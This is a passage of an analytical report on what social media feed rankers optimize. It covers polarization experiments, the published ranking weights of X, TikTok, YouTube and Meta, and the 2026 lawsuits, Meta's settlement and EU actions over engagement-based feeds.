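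For comparison, one-off interventions such as watching a video or talking to an opponent reduce the gap by an average of 5.4 points, according to a review that Stray and colleagues cite, but the effect fades. A ranker can run indefinitely for millions of people at little extra cost, so even a small effect could be worth having. The final survey took place while the extension was still running, so it is unknown whether the ranker's effect lasts after someone stops using it.

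### Less polarization without less engagement

The challenge's paper claims to reduce polarization "without sacrificing engagement" and concludes that the economics do not rule out healthier algorithms. Both claims depend on which measure of engagement is used.

*Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev et al., 2024), the experiment's public registration, lists time spent across all three platforms combined as a primary outcome. That total fell by 0.19 minutes a day from an average of 8.7 minutes, a loss of about 2%, with a confidence interval running from a loss of nearly 5% to a gain of 0.3%. The loss falls just short of statistical significance, but the experiment does not show that engagement held up. It also cannot exclude a loss that companies would consider large, given that Kuaishou considers a change worth releasing if it raises watch time by 0.131%.

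The effect varied by platform, according to the paper's abstract. Time spent fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit but rose by about 11% on X. Meta, which owns Facebook, gains nothing from extra time on X. The challenge's team says it doesn't know why the platforms differ.

Even the rise in time spent on X probably reflects only the two Jigsaw rankers, not all five. The published time figures for all five match those for the Jigsaw rankers alone to within a thousandth of a minute on every platform. The analysis compares people who joined on the same day and had been under treatment for the same number of days on the same date. The control group's days under treatment were counted from the start of the Jigsaw rankers, a month before the others, so the other three rankers probably had almost nobody to be compared with and dropped out of the estimate. A plain average of the five separate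 estimates gives a gain on X of 0.13 minutes a day instead of 0.32, and Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute.

Combined time fell by about 0.7 minutes a day, or 8%, among participants who didn't lean Democratic, but hardly changed among Democrats. Democrats made up 62% of the sample, so a platform with an even split might lose more time than the sample average suggests, although the difference between the two groups is only weakly significant. The extension recorded only desktop use, so it is unclear whether people who spent less time on a computer spent more on their phones.

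The week-long study of X has a similar problem. The preprint by Piccardi and colleagues reports no significant effect on engagement, but people who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. The study was too small to distinguish these falls of 38% and 16% from chance, though Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge that the differences were consistently in the expected direction. A company with millions of users in each test group would know within days whether such falls were real.

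The Bluesky trial offers better support, but for a different claim. After the election, people on the redesigned feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people on the engagement feed did, and neither feed significantly changed how much people engaged with toxic or emotionally charged posts. Enjoyment is closer to the purpose of a feed than engagement is, but a company that decides what to launch based on its number of daily users would want evidence about that number.

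On X, the Jigsaw ranker that penalized toxic posts reduced polarization, left reported experience about the same, and increased the time people spent on the site on a computer by about 16%. If that result holds up, X's own ranker was not maximizing engagement, and some of the hostility in its feed did not benefit the company. But more engagement did not always mean a better feed in this experiment. The Challenging Stereotypes ranker raised the number of likes, shares and other actions by about 11%, but the people who used it reported worse experiences.

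The amount of engagement lost by re-ranking a feed may also depend on when it is measured. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modelled the effect of a chronological feed on engagement on X and found that its sign varied by month, with engagement increasing in about a third of the months. Most of the experiments in this section ran only through an election autumn, so their results could easily reflect an unusual period.

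## What deployed feeds optimize now

The rankers in those experiments stopped when the researchers switched them off. The platforms' own rankers have kept changing, and most of the companies now say that they aim for something better than clicks. A company can mean several things by that. In rising order of strength, it can:

1. add a signal other than engagement to the score, such as a predicted survey answer
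2. give that signal enough weight to change which posts people see
3. judge new versions of the ranker by something other than engagement, which means a new launch metric
4. make the result the default, so that people get it without choosing it

The first step requires almost no sacrifice, because a signal with a small weight can leave the order of posts unchanged. A company can take the second step and then retreat because it hasn't taken the third, as Facebook did with its models of what was "bad for the world". The fourth step changes little if the better feed is behind a menu that few people open.

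The signal has to be something other than engagement. Otherwise, Facebook's 2018 switch to meaningful social interactions would pass the whole test, because it changed the signals, the weights, the launch metric and the default together, even though it still rewarded likes, comments and reshares. Survey answers clearly qualify. "Not interested" buttons are a borderline case because clicks are recorded behaviour, but people click them to state a preference, so it seems fair to count them, along with mutes, blocks and reports.

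Companies readily announce the first step but rarely publish weights or launch metrics, so outsiders learn about the second and third steps mostly from leaked documents, research papers and released code.

### YouTube

YouTube switched from clicks to watch time in 2012 and later added surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It uses the answers to calculate "valued watch time", which OutlierKit's *YouTube Satisfaction Signals* defines as the time viewers spend on videos they rate four or five stars. A model predicts the ratings of viewers who don't answer.

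Suppose a viewer would watch video A for ten minutes with a 30% chance of rating it four or five stars, and video B for six minutes with a 90% chance. Ranking by watch time puts A first, but ranking by valued watch time, which here is the minutes multiplied by that chance, puts B first, with 5.4 minutes to A's 3.

Valued watch time still counts minutes, though. The student who meant to watch for ten minutes and stayed for ninety would add close to ninety minutes to it. The measure excludes videos that people watch and then think poorly of, but it can't show that a session was too long.

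YouTube's current help pages list two goals for its algorithm: to help each viewer find videos they want to watch, and to maximize long-term viewer satisfaction. The signals YouTube lists include dislikes, "Not interested" clicks, requests not to recommend a channel, and satisfaction surveys. The home page relies mainly on a viewer's watch history, while suggestions for what to play next rely mainly on the video now playing.

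Todd Beaupré, who leads growth and discovery at YouTube, described the home page in an interview as an attempt to find what will make a particular viewer "happy today". Search Engine Journal, which reported the interview, adds that clickthrough rate and watch time remain important alongside surveys. A video that makes someone happy today may do nothing for her long-term satisfaction, so optimizing for each would lead to different launch metrics.

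YouTube has taken the first step, and says it has done so in the default feed. Whether it has taken the second is unknown. OutlierKit, a company that sells tools to video creators, reviewed YouTube's public statements and concluded that YouTube has never published how much each signal weighs, so nobody outside YouTube can tell whether B would appear above A.

The paper by Wang and colleagues is the best evidence on the third step, but it describes the target of the online tests sometimes as satisfaction and sometimes as engagement. The agents it describes can also rewrite the ranker's reward, so a weight that YouTube published this month could be out of date by next month.

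YouTube is also adding custom feeds that let viewers build their own home tabs around a mood or an interest, according to OutlierKit's *YouTube Algorithm Updates 2026*.

### Facebook and Instagram

Facebook announced in 2019 that it had begun using surveys in ranking. In April 2021, it said it would ask more people whether particular posts were worth their time and use the answers to predict which posts others would find worthwhile, but it didn't say how much weight the predictions would get.

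The leaked documents from the same period are more informative. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the Washington Post's analysis of them, describes how the weights on emojis, videos and particular subjects changed over the years. Facebook evidently adjusted its value model often, sometimes in response to evidence of harm, as with the angry reaction. But Zuckerberg's answer to Stepanov in 2020 shows that Facebook launched only changes whose effect on MSI, the launch metric, was acceptable.

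In 2023 Meta published "system cards" that explain how each ranker on Facebook and Instagram works. The cards list the kinds of signals and predictions involved but not their weights, so readers can't tell how much each kind affects the ranking.

Politics is the one subject on which Meta changed the default for everyone. In 2021 Facebook began to put less weight on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. In February 2024 Meta's Instagram and Threads stopped recommending political posts from accounts a user didn't follow unless the user asked for them. In January 2025 Meta reversed course and said it would treat political content much like any other, ranking it by signals such as what people like and look at, with a setting for people who want less.

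For about four years, Meta's default feeds relied less on engagement for one kind of post. The company then announced that it was reversing this, which was easy to do because it had changed a weight and a setting.

### X's published weights

X has published much more about its ranker than the other platforms. On 13 August 2026, it added the weights that its May release had left out, along with much of the code for training the model and filtering posts. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that people would be "fairly shocked" by what the company was releasing.

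*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) gives the main weights. The table compares them with the weights in Twitter's 2023 code. A repost counts as 1 in both years.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 27, later 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then responds to | 75 | – |
| Follow the author | – | 4 |
| Quote, or share by direct message | – | 5 |
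| Share by copying the link | – | 20 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 |

The first figure for replies comes from Messing and the second from a list that Social Media Today took from X's documentation. The 2023 report weight comes from helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*.

X's ranker now counts a reply as worth ten likes, the same ratio as in the earlier example of posts A and B, so it would put A first. Replies count for much less than they did in 2023, and the largest reward goes to posts whose links people copy and send elsewhere, which brings in readers from outside X. Both changes shift weight from one kind of engagement to another, and Social Media Today also found no major change in approach.

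The negative weights, the part of the formula closest to a stated preference, are −43.2 for "Not interested", −58.8 for a mute, −31.2 for a block and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take that action, not the number of people who already have. On 14 August, X's engineers added a comment to the code to correct people who had concluded after the release that one report cancels 468 likes. X puts the average probability of a report at less than a thousandth of the probability of a like, so the report term typically subtracts less than 0.234 (234/1,000) for every 0.5 that the like term adds.

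The table below works this through for one imaginary post.

| Predicted response | Prediction | Weight | Adds to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Reply | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.005 |
| Copy the link | 1 in 5,000 | 20 | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking | 5 seconds | 0.004 per second | 0.020 |
| Report | 1 in 100,000 | −234 | −0.002 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, lists viewing time with the smallest weight. Yet in an example with invented predictions, five seconds of predicted viewing adds 0.020 to a post's score, while the like, reply and copied link together add 0.014. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns that the model may rescale its time estimates before the formula uses them, which would change the result. But the example shows that a list of weights reveals little about what a feed rewards. How often each action occurs matters as much, and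 so does how much its prediction varies between posts, because a term that adds the same amount to every post can't change their order.

The August code predicts about sixty responses, up from fifteen in May. The weights that Antipov and Social Media Today list are all for things people do on the site. X sometimes places a survey in the feed's twelfth slot, but neither source lists a weight for the answers.

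### After the sum

X's engineers kept a few hand-written rules, which apply to the score after the model has produced it. Some deliberately lower engagement, at least in the short run.

One such rule limits repetition. The first post by an author keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. The published settings give the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of the author's posts already in the list. Another step reorders roughly the top 150 posts so that adjacent ones are less alike. A third step can lift one post with under 1,000 views, from an author with under 1,000 followers, to about the fifteenth slot.

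The ranking system multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, so a stranger's post needs a score a third higher to rank equally. Following an account is about the clearest way to state a preference on social media. But the discount also applies to replies and reposts by followed accounts, and it is too small to hold back a stranger's post when the model predicts that the user will reply to it.

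In July 2026 X added a boost for mutual followers, people who follow each other. Nikita Bier, its head of product, said the ranker had lacked information about these ties, which made replies feel "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*). His reason concerns how the site feels to use, and the code implements the boost by raising the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20 for original posts by mutual followers.

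X's boost favors friends' posts that the user is likely to reply to. A post with a predicted 2% chance of a reply gains 0.30 in score, while a post the user would read with interest but not answer, with a predicted 0.1% chance, gains 0.015.

Replies may be a particularly bad guide to what people value. Spider's Web's *Użytkownicy X angażują się coraz mocniej* (2026) describes a study published in August 2026 in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers collected posts from the feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and compared the values expressed in them with the values the users said they held. Accounts that people chose to follow mostly matched their values. The ranker's picks more often clashed with those values, and so did the posts people replied to. A reply to a friend may well mean something different from a reply to a stranger,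 so the July change could still improve the feed, but X hasn't published a test of it.

### What the X release leaves out

A reader of the August code can see how X combines predictions but can't reproduce them. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous inventory of the release, lists as absent the trained values of the live model, the software that assembles each user's history, the advertising auction and several thresholds for filtering posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued about the 2023 release that the data matters more than the code, because two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm.

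Using a single large model makes X's feed harder to inspect. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the Grok-based code less transparent than it seems. He notes that earlier versions openly contained preferences for Elon Musk's posts and measurements that treated Republican and Democratic posts differently. Any such preference now, deliberate or accidental, would be spread across the trained model's weights, where no one could find it by reading.

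The settings may also differ between users, because some of the parameters for promoting small accounts depend on a user's experimental group. The code also contains a complete alternative way of scoring posts, which is switched off in the published version. In January Musk promised a new release every four weeks (reported by PPC Land), but the major ones came on 20 January, 15 May and 13 August. In July he also promised that outside reviewers would check whether the live system matched the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

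X hasn't published its launch metric either. Musk has said since he bought the company that it should maximize "unregretted user-seconds". The published formula counts seconds, but its closest measure of regret is the chance that a user will click "Not interested", mute, block or report. People who regret an hour of scrolling usually do none of these.

Messing found that Twitter's 2023 code sent figures about Musk's posts to the platform on which the company ran its experiments. Before shipping a change, engineers could therefore see whether it would reduce the reach of his posts. This would let the company favor him without putting a preference for him in the score.

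### Time on X

In October 2026 Musk said X was also developing models that better predict how long a user will look at a post and whether she will read it to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) notes that X hadn't explained the rollout or how much influence the new predictions would have relative to existing signals. YouTube made a similar change in 2012. X's change should help with posts that get clicks but disappoint, and it is a better measure of engagement.

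Predicted viewing time can gain influence over the ranking while its weight stays at 0.004. A model that can't distinguish which posts will hold a person's attention predicts about the same number of seconds for all of them, so the term has little effect on the order. If the predictions improve, they differ more from post to post, and viewing time starts to determine which posts come first.

Average time on X in the United States rose by nearly 40% from about July, according to data from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invested in X. Time on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok barely changed, and time on Reddit fell by about 10%. The number of active users stayed fairly level until November, when daily users rose by about 8%. Moses Sternstein, who wrote the analysis, considered the football World Cup, international tensions and the American elections, and found that none of them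 alone explained the pattern. He didn't rule out a fault in the data.

The increase began in the month X introduced the boost for mutual followers, but that is weak evidence that the boost caused it, because X changes its ranker all the time. The figures also can't show whether the posts improved or only became more "moreish", Kleinberg and colleagues' term for content that makes people want more of it.

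X's default feed remains the algorithmic one, "For You". The chronological alternative, "Following", is a tab that people have to choose.

### TikTok and Pinterest

TikTok said in 2020 that its recommendations depend on how people interact with videos, on details of the videos such as captions and sounds, and on device and account settings. It gave one example of how it weights these factors, saying that finishing a longer video is a strong signal and living in the same country as its creator is a weak one.

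In December 2021 the New York Times obtained an internal document that explained the system to TikTok's non-technical staff. It included a simplified formula:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

Here P is a predicted probability, E an expected amount and V the value the company puts on each response. X uses the same kind of value model, but TikTok's included watch time from the start. The document also listed retention (whether users come back) and time spent as the two measures the company aimed to raise. Because it was written for employees, it is less likely to flatter the company than a public description, and both the score and the goal it described were engagement. The formula is five years old, and TikTok has surely revised it.

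Pinterest presents itself as the platform that did change. Its chief executive, Bill Ready, has said the company tuned its ranking towards what people deliberately save and away from how long they look. Saving a pin takes a decision, so it's probably better evidence of what someone wants than a pause in scrolling. But a save is still recorded behaviour, so by the strict form of the test Pinterest has replaced one engagement signal with a better one. Its engineers' 2026 paper on long-term rewards supports this reading, since they judged their work by whether engagement and retention rose.

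### Threads and Bluesky

Some platforms let users adjust their own feeds. In February 2026 Threads introduced "Dear Algo", which lets a user write a public post asking to see more or less of a subject and adjusts their feed for three days. Such a request is a stated preference, and it can express things that a fixed set of buttons can't. But the change is temporary, and the underlying ranker still predicts engagement.

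Bluesky goes much further and lets anyone write a feed, host it on their own computer and offer it to other users, who can pin it beside the platform's own feeds. When a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends her identifier to the feed's server, which returns a list of posts in whatever order the feed's author likes. Bluesky places no limits on that list. Some feeds cover a particular subject, and one called "Quiet Posters" favours people who seldom post. Services such as Graze let people build feeds without writing code. Graze hosts thousands of feeds, many with tens of thousands of users.

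Greenwood and Garg (2026) describe one of these feeds in detail in *Paper Skygest*. The feed shows each user the posts about academic papers by people they follow, newest first, without making any predictions about the user. Greenwood and Garg announced it on Bluesky in March 2025 and paid nobody to use it. By September, it averaged 1,029 users a day.

About half of those who tried the feed more than a few times had nearly stopped using it after a week. The others used it nearly as much sixteen weeks later as in their second week, so a feed can keep users without being designed to maximize anything. One user welcomed it because her home feed "had descended into full politics".

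Paper Skygest also reports that users were four times as likely to like the first post in the feed as one that never rose above fifth place. Greenwood and Garg's feed is chronological, so the top post isn't there because anyone judged it the best. Likes therefore partly reflect a post's position, and a ranker trained on them without correcting for this will overestimate the appeal of whatever it put on top.

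### How many people choose

There is little data on how many people use optional feeds. About a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X had already chosen the chronological feed before it began. They had volunteered for paid research, so the share among all users may be quite different, but it's a sizeable minority for a feed that people have to select. The chronological feed is also the simplest option to choose, since it's a tab at the top of the screen.

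Paper Skygest has a thousand daily users, about 0.1% of the million or more people who used Bluesky each day in October 2025. That is a success for a feed about academic papers, and other custom feeds are far larger. But Bluesky had about 40 million accounts, far fewer than the billions of users on platforms where a company picks the default feed.

An optional feed can matter to the people who use it while changing the platform very little. If 5% of users moved to a feed that halved the hostile posts they saw, views of hostile posts would fall by 2.5% across the platform, and those users' friends and opponents would still be writing for the other 95%. Changing the default would reach nearly everyone, including people who have never opened their settings.

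The table applies the four steps to each platform. "Company" marks what a company says about itself, and "document" marks published code, research papers and leaked files.

| Platform | Signals other than engagement | Weight or launch metric | Default or option | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Survey ratings, dislikes, "Not interested" (company) | Weights unpublished; tests aim at "north star" business metrics (document) | Default; custom feeds are an option | 2026 |
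| Facebook and Instagram | Predicted "worth your time" answers (company) | Weights unpublished; MSI and app opens decided launches (document) | Default; political setting is an option | 2020–2025 |
| X | "Not interested", mute, block, report (document) | −43.2, −58.8, −31.2, −234 (document); launch metric unpublished | "For You" is the default; "Following" is an option | August 2026 |
| TikTok | None in the reported formula (document) | Weights unpublished; retention and time spent are the goals (document) | Default | 2021 |
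| Pinterest | None clearly; more emphasis on saves (company) | Engagement and retention in tests (document) | Default | 2026 |
| Threads | Written requests that last three days (company) | Weights unpublished | Option | 2026 |
| Bluesky | Whatever a custom feed's author chooses (document) | No common metric for custom feeds | Option | 2025 |

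## Whose goal the ranker serves: revenue, courts and regulators

By December 2026, no large platform had shown outsiders that it judges its ranker by anything other than engagement or the resulting business outcomes. One explanation is that engagement brings in revenue, so the ranker does what its owner wants. If so, the feed isn't a case of proxy gaming, and better measurement wouldn't change it because the company already measures what it cares about.

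### The argument from revenue

The argument has four steps:

1. The owner wants the feed to earn advertising revenue.
2. Advertising revenue grows with the attention that users give the platform.
3. Engagement measures that attention well, so a ranker that raises engagement raises revenue.
4. Proxy gaming means raising a proxy in ways that don't serve the goal it stands for.

A ranker that raises engagement therefore achieves its goal and is not gaming a proxy. Its users may still be worse off because of a conflict of interest, as a patient is when her doctor earns a commission on the pills he prescribes.

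People with very different interests accept the first two steps. The law firm Slaughter and May wrote in a client briefing that platforms' "primary commercial incentive is to drive user engagement", which in turn serves advertisers. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in May 2026 that the risks to children online "are not accidental" and blamed business models that treat attention as a commodity (Malay Mail, 2026). In their 2021 list, Hendrycks and colleagues had described the harm from click-maximizing feeds as unintended.

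Mark Zuckerberg seems to have departed from the first step in 2018, when he accepted that people would spend less time on Facebook. But his staff feared that users were leaving, so the change also protected later revenue. The first step still holds if "revenue" means revenue over years.

That amendment causes trouble for the third step. A platform's advertising revenue is roughly

users × hours per user × ads per hour × price per ad

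and engagement in a short test mostly captures the hours. Suppose a new ranker raises the time each user spends by 2% but drives away an extra 0.1% of users every month. In a two-week test, the company sees the 2% gain and a loss of about 0.05% of users, which it would need millions of people in each group to detect. From the twentieth month, the new ranker earns less per month than the old one would have. After a little more than three years, it has earned less in total.

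Facebook's year-long test of notifications found a reversal of this kind. So engagement can be a poor proxy even for the owner's goal, and a ranker that raises it in such ways is gaming the proxy, which harms shareholders as well as users.

In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), Tom Cunningham and colleagues pooled what people from industry and academia could document from public evidence. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention. They also found that platforms can increase it further by adding other signals, such as measures of an item's quality and surveys about particular items. Engagement is thus a good but imperfect proxy for revenue. Companies choose which of their tests to publish, though, so the public record probably overstates how often a better feed also increases revenue.

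According to the New York Times, Facebook weakened a model meant to reduce posts that were "bad for the world" after people began opening the app less often. If that drop would have lasted, keeping the stronger model would have cost Facebook money, and the company put its own interest ahead of its users'. If users would have come back to a better feed after some months, as they did when Facebook sent fewer notifications, the company misjudged its own interest. Nobody knows which is true, because Facebook based its decision on the short-run drop.

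### Users who stay but would rather not

Retention is a better proxy for revenue than clicks are, and it loosely limits how badly a company can treat its users. The user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model keeps opening the app until a visit is worth nothing to her, so retention stays perfect while nearly all the value disappears.

Users can stay on a platform even if they would all be better off if nobody used it. Suppose a student loses 1 point of wellbeing by using an app that all her friends use, but would lose 4 by being the only one who doesn't use it. She stays, and her friends stay for the same reason, although they would all be at 0 if nobody used the app. Leonardo Bursztyn's study of American students and TikTok suggests that many are in roughly this position.

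In such a trap the owner's and the user's interests are opposed, and refining the owner's metrics will not reconcile them, since time, retention and revenue are all high. However, the study concerns whole platforms, so it does not isolate the effect of ranking. A student could also feel trapped on an app that showed her friends' posts in chronological order.

How companies responded to evidence of harm from their feeds helps to separate the two readings. A company that wanted its users to do well but had picked a poor proxy would change the proxy on learning that it did harm, while one that wanted revenue would make the fixes that cost it little. Facebook stopped counting the angry reaction, but Zuckerberg refused fixes that would hurt the launch metric, and in 2025 Meta stopped giving engagement less weight when ranking political posts. This record fits the revenue reading better, although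 the policy on political posts lasted for years and probably cost Meta some revenue.

The revenue argument therefore holds for much of the harm, but not all of it. Clickbait, excess notifications and other features that wear users out are proxy gaming even by the shareholders' standard, and a company can profit from fixing them. But when users are trapped, or the content is hard to stop consuming but not bad enough to drive them away, the company gains from the harm and has no reason to stop until someone outside the company gives it one.

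### Juries

American plaintiffs couldn't easily attack the ranking of posts, because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects platforms from most claims over what their users publish, and the First Amendment protects a publisher's choices about what to print. The plaintiffs sued over design instead. In April 2026, Massachusetts's highest court ruled that Section 230 does not bar a state's claims about the design of Meta's apps, according to PPC Land (2026).

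On 24 March 2026 a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed $375 million in penalties. In August the court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to repair the harm and capped use by under-18 accounts at 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. The ranker still chooses what minors see within that limit.

On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and ordered them to pay a combined $6 million in damages. The verdict did not change their feeds, and Meta is appealing. Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, or about $6 million every thirteen minutes. The verdict matters mostly for how it may affect the thousands of similar suits that individuals and school districts have brought.

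### What Meta agreed to

A larger case ended in a settlement on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial in Oakland, when a federal judge entered a consent judgment (a court order whose terms both sides have agreed to). The attorneys general of 51 states and territories had alleged that Meta used its technology to "ensnare young people" and misled the public about the risks. Their claim put the conflict-of-interest reading of the feed in legal terms. Meta denied the allegations and any liability.

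Most of the terms that bind Meta concern time. Teenagers in the settling states get a default limit of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook combined, which only a parent can loosen. Meta must block them from midnight to 6am and interrupt them after 60 and 90 minutes of daily use, with a further notice after any 15 minutes without a break. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the limit, so a teenager who has used up her two hours on short videos can still watch a long one. PPC Land, which covers the advertising trade, points out that this exemption gives Meta a reason to move teenagers towards longer formats.

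A second group of terms changes the interface. Meta must hide like counts from teenagers by default, let them turn off autoplay, and disable filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.

Under its settlement with the states, Meta must by late December 2026 let teenagers choose a "Non-Personalized Feed", which shows posts from the accounts they follow in chronological order, as their default home feed. Those who don't choose it keep the personalized feed. Meta must ask within ten days of identifying a new teen account, and then every 90 days unless the teenager turns the reminders off, and it may not preselect an answer. Parents who supervise an account can impose the chronological feed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objects in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that the most significant lever for reducing compulsive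 use is only an option. The complaint is fair, but a repeated question with neither answer preselected should lead more teenagers to switch than a tab or a buried setting does. Meta will soon have figures on how many switch, which would be worth knowing.

Meta must also maintain its measures against repeated exposure to certain posts that are acceptable one at a time, such as those about weight, muscular bodies or mental distress. Meta says Instagram already has such measures. They limit what the ranker may show repeatedly, but it still maximizes the same score within those limits.

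An independent auditor with access to raw data and internal documents will check whether Meta has carried out the terms and will publish a summary of each report. None of the terms prescribes what the ranker should optimize, so the auditor has no standard for faulting the value model or the launch metric.

Reactions to the settlement differed sharply. The California Attorney General promised changes that would reduce the risk of harm within months (*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). New York Times reporter Cecilia Kang said the deal "strikes at the heart of Meta's business". EPIC wrote that the system producing the harm "remains substantially intact".

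The size of the payments supports EPIC's view. Meta will pay at most about $17.2 billion over ten years, according to the agreement's exhibits, although the company puts the figure at about $18 billion. The guaranteed part of the main payments is $1.17 billion a year, less than two days of Meta's advertising revenue. Its shares closed up about 1% on the day, Daily Legal News (2026) reported, though investors may simply have been glad that the trial was over. In *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, Calvert (2026) reminds disappointed campaigners that neither party to a voluntary settlement gets everything it wanted. Meta was probably less willing to change the ranking objective than to make any other concession.

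The time limits slightly reduce Meta's incentive to lengthen teenagers' visits, because once a teenager has reached two hours, a more engaging feed earns nothing extra from her that day. Meta can still raise the other terms in the revenue formula by showing more ads per hour or charging more for each ad. The incentive is unchanged for adults and for teenagers who stay under two hours.

### Why Meta wants company

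When Meta (2026) announced the settlement, it called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules, saying "we cannot do it alone". The claim is self-serving, but there is evidence for it from the 2020 trials, in which people who left Facebook spent most of the freed time on other apps. A company that makes its feed less compelling may lose users' time to a rival while the users gain very little.

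The settlement is meant to solve this problem with money. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under equivalent obligations, Meta's limit falls to one hour per app and the night block runs from 10pm to 7am. Another $5 billion of Meta's payments depends on its rivals adopting the rules and, broadly, on the richest of them paying comparable sums. Meta is urging its competitors to adopt the rules even though that would cost it billions, which suggests that it worries more about losing teenagers to them than about the payments.

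In September 2026 Meta's competitor TikTok settled with Alabama for at least $100 million, according to CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns*. The terms apply only in Alabama and closely follow Meta's, with a two-hour limit, a night block, the same three pauses and a non-personalized feed that teenagers may select.

### Brussels and the score

European regulators can act without a trial. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, the largest platforms must assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Act lists adapting their recommender systems as one possible step. These platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, though it need not be the default. If the European Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual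 turnover.

In February 2026 the European Commission made a preliminary finding against TikTok's addictive design, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It also found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night. The Commission mostly suggested interface changes, namely disabling infinite scroll over time and adding effective breaks. It also suggested "adapting" the recommender, but did not specify how. TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless". In July the Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Instagram and Facebook, naming the same four features.

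On 6 November the European Commission challenged the ranking itself. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports officials as saying that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender before. With psychologists and psychiatrists, they analysed about 20,000 videos, deliberately choosing ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules and that might look harmless one at a time. They also had TikTok's internal documents and data, and said they had enough evidence without the exact algorithm.

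The Commission found that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed don't work well and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. According to the press release, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), this is because the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of users' "choice to see less of certain content". The Commission's suggested remedies include relying more on explicit preferences and disabling viewing time as a signal.

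In the 2021 formula in TikTok's internal document, this would mean setting V(playtime), the value of a second of viewing, to zero. In a hypothetical example with two videos, ignoring comments and plays, a like is worth 10 and a second of viewing 0.02.

| Video | P(like) | Expected viewing | Score now | Score without viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme dieting | 0.02 | 50 seconds | 1.2 | 0.2 |
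| A cooking tip | 0.05 | 15 seconds | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The dieting video comes first only because the user would stare at it. Without viewing time, the cooking tip wins.

This is the only measure so far that would have a company change its ranking objective, and the ranking would still depend a good deal on engagement. A user who taps "like" on dieting videos as well as watching them would still get them. Losing the signal would also be worse for people who scroll without tapping anything, because TikTok would know very little about them and would probably show them whatever is popular. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026), and has the right to contest the evidence before the Commission decides.

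In September the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired the provision. The word "solely" could leave the rule with almost no effect, because a company could comply by adding a survey term to its ranking formula with too little weight to change the order of any posts. To prevent this, regulators would have to compare the order of posts with and without the other signals.

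According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Commission's earlier guidelines on protecting minors were the first regulatory framework to separate implicit engagement signals, such as scrolling and clicks, from explicit input, such as selected preferences and survey answers. The guidelines recommend that users' feedback have a "lasting impact" on their feeds. Members of the European Parliament want to go further and ban engagement-based recommenders for minors, according to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*, but their call isn't binding.

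### State laws and the free-speech objection

California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both signed in 2024, prohibit platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" unless a parent consents. Both laws broadly define such a feed as one that selects or orders posts using information associated with the user or their device. Platforms may still show minors a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow.

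Neither definition mentions engagement. A feed that ranked posts by predicted survey answers, or by an estimate of what leaves a particular teenager better off, would also use information about her and would probably need a parent's consent. The laws are simple to enforce because an inspector only has to check whether the ranker uses personal data, but a company gains no legal advantage under them by switching its ranker to a better target.

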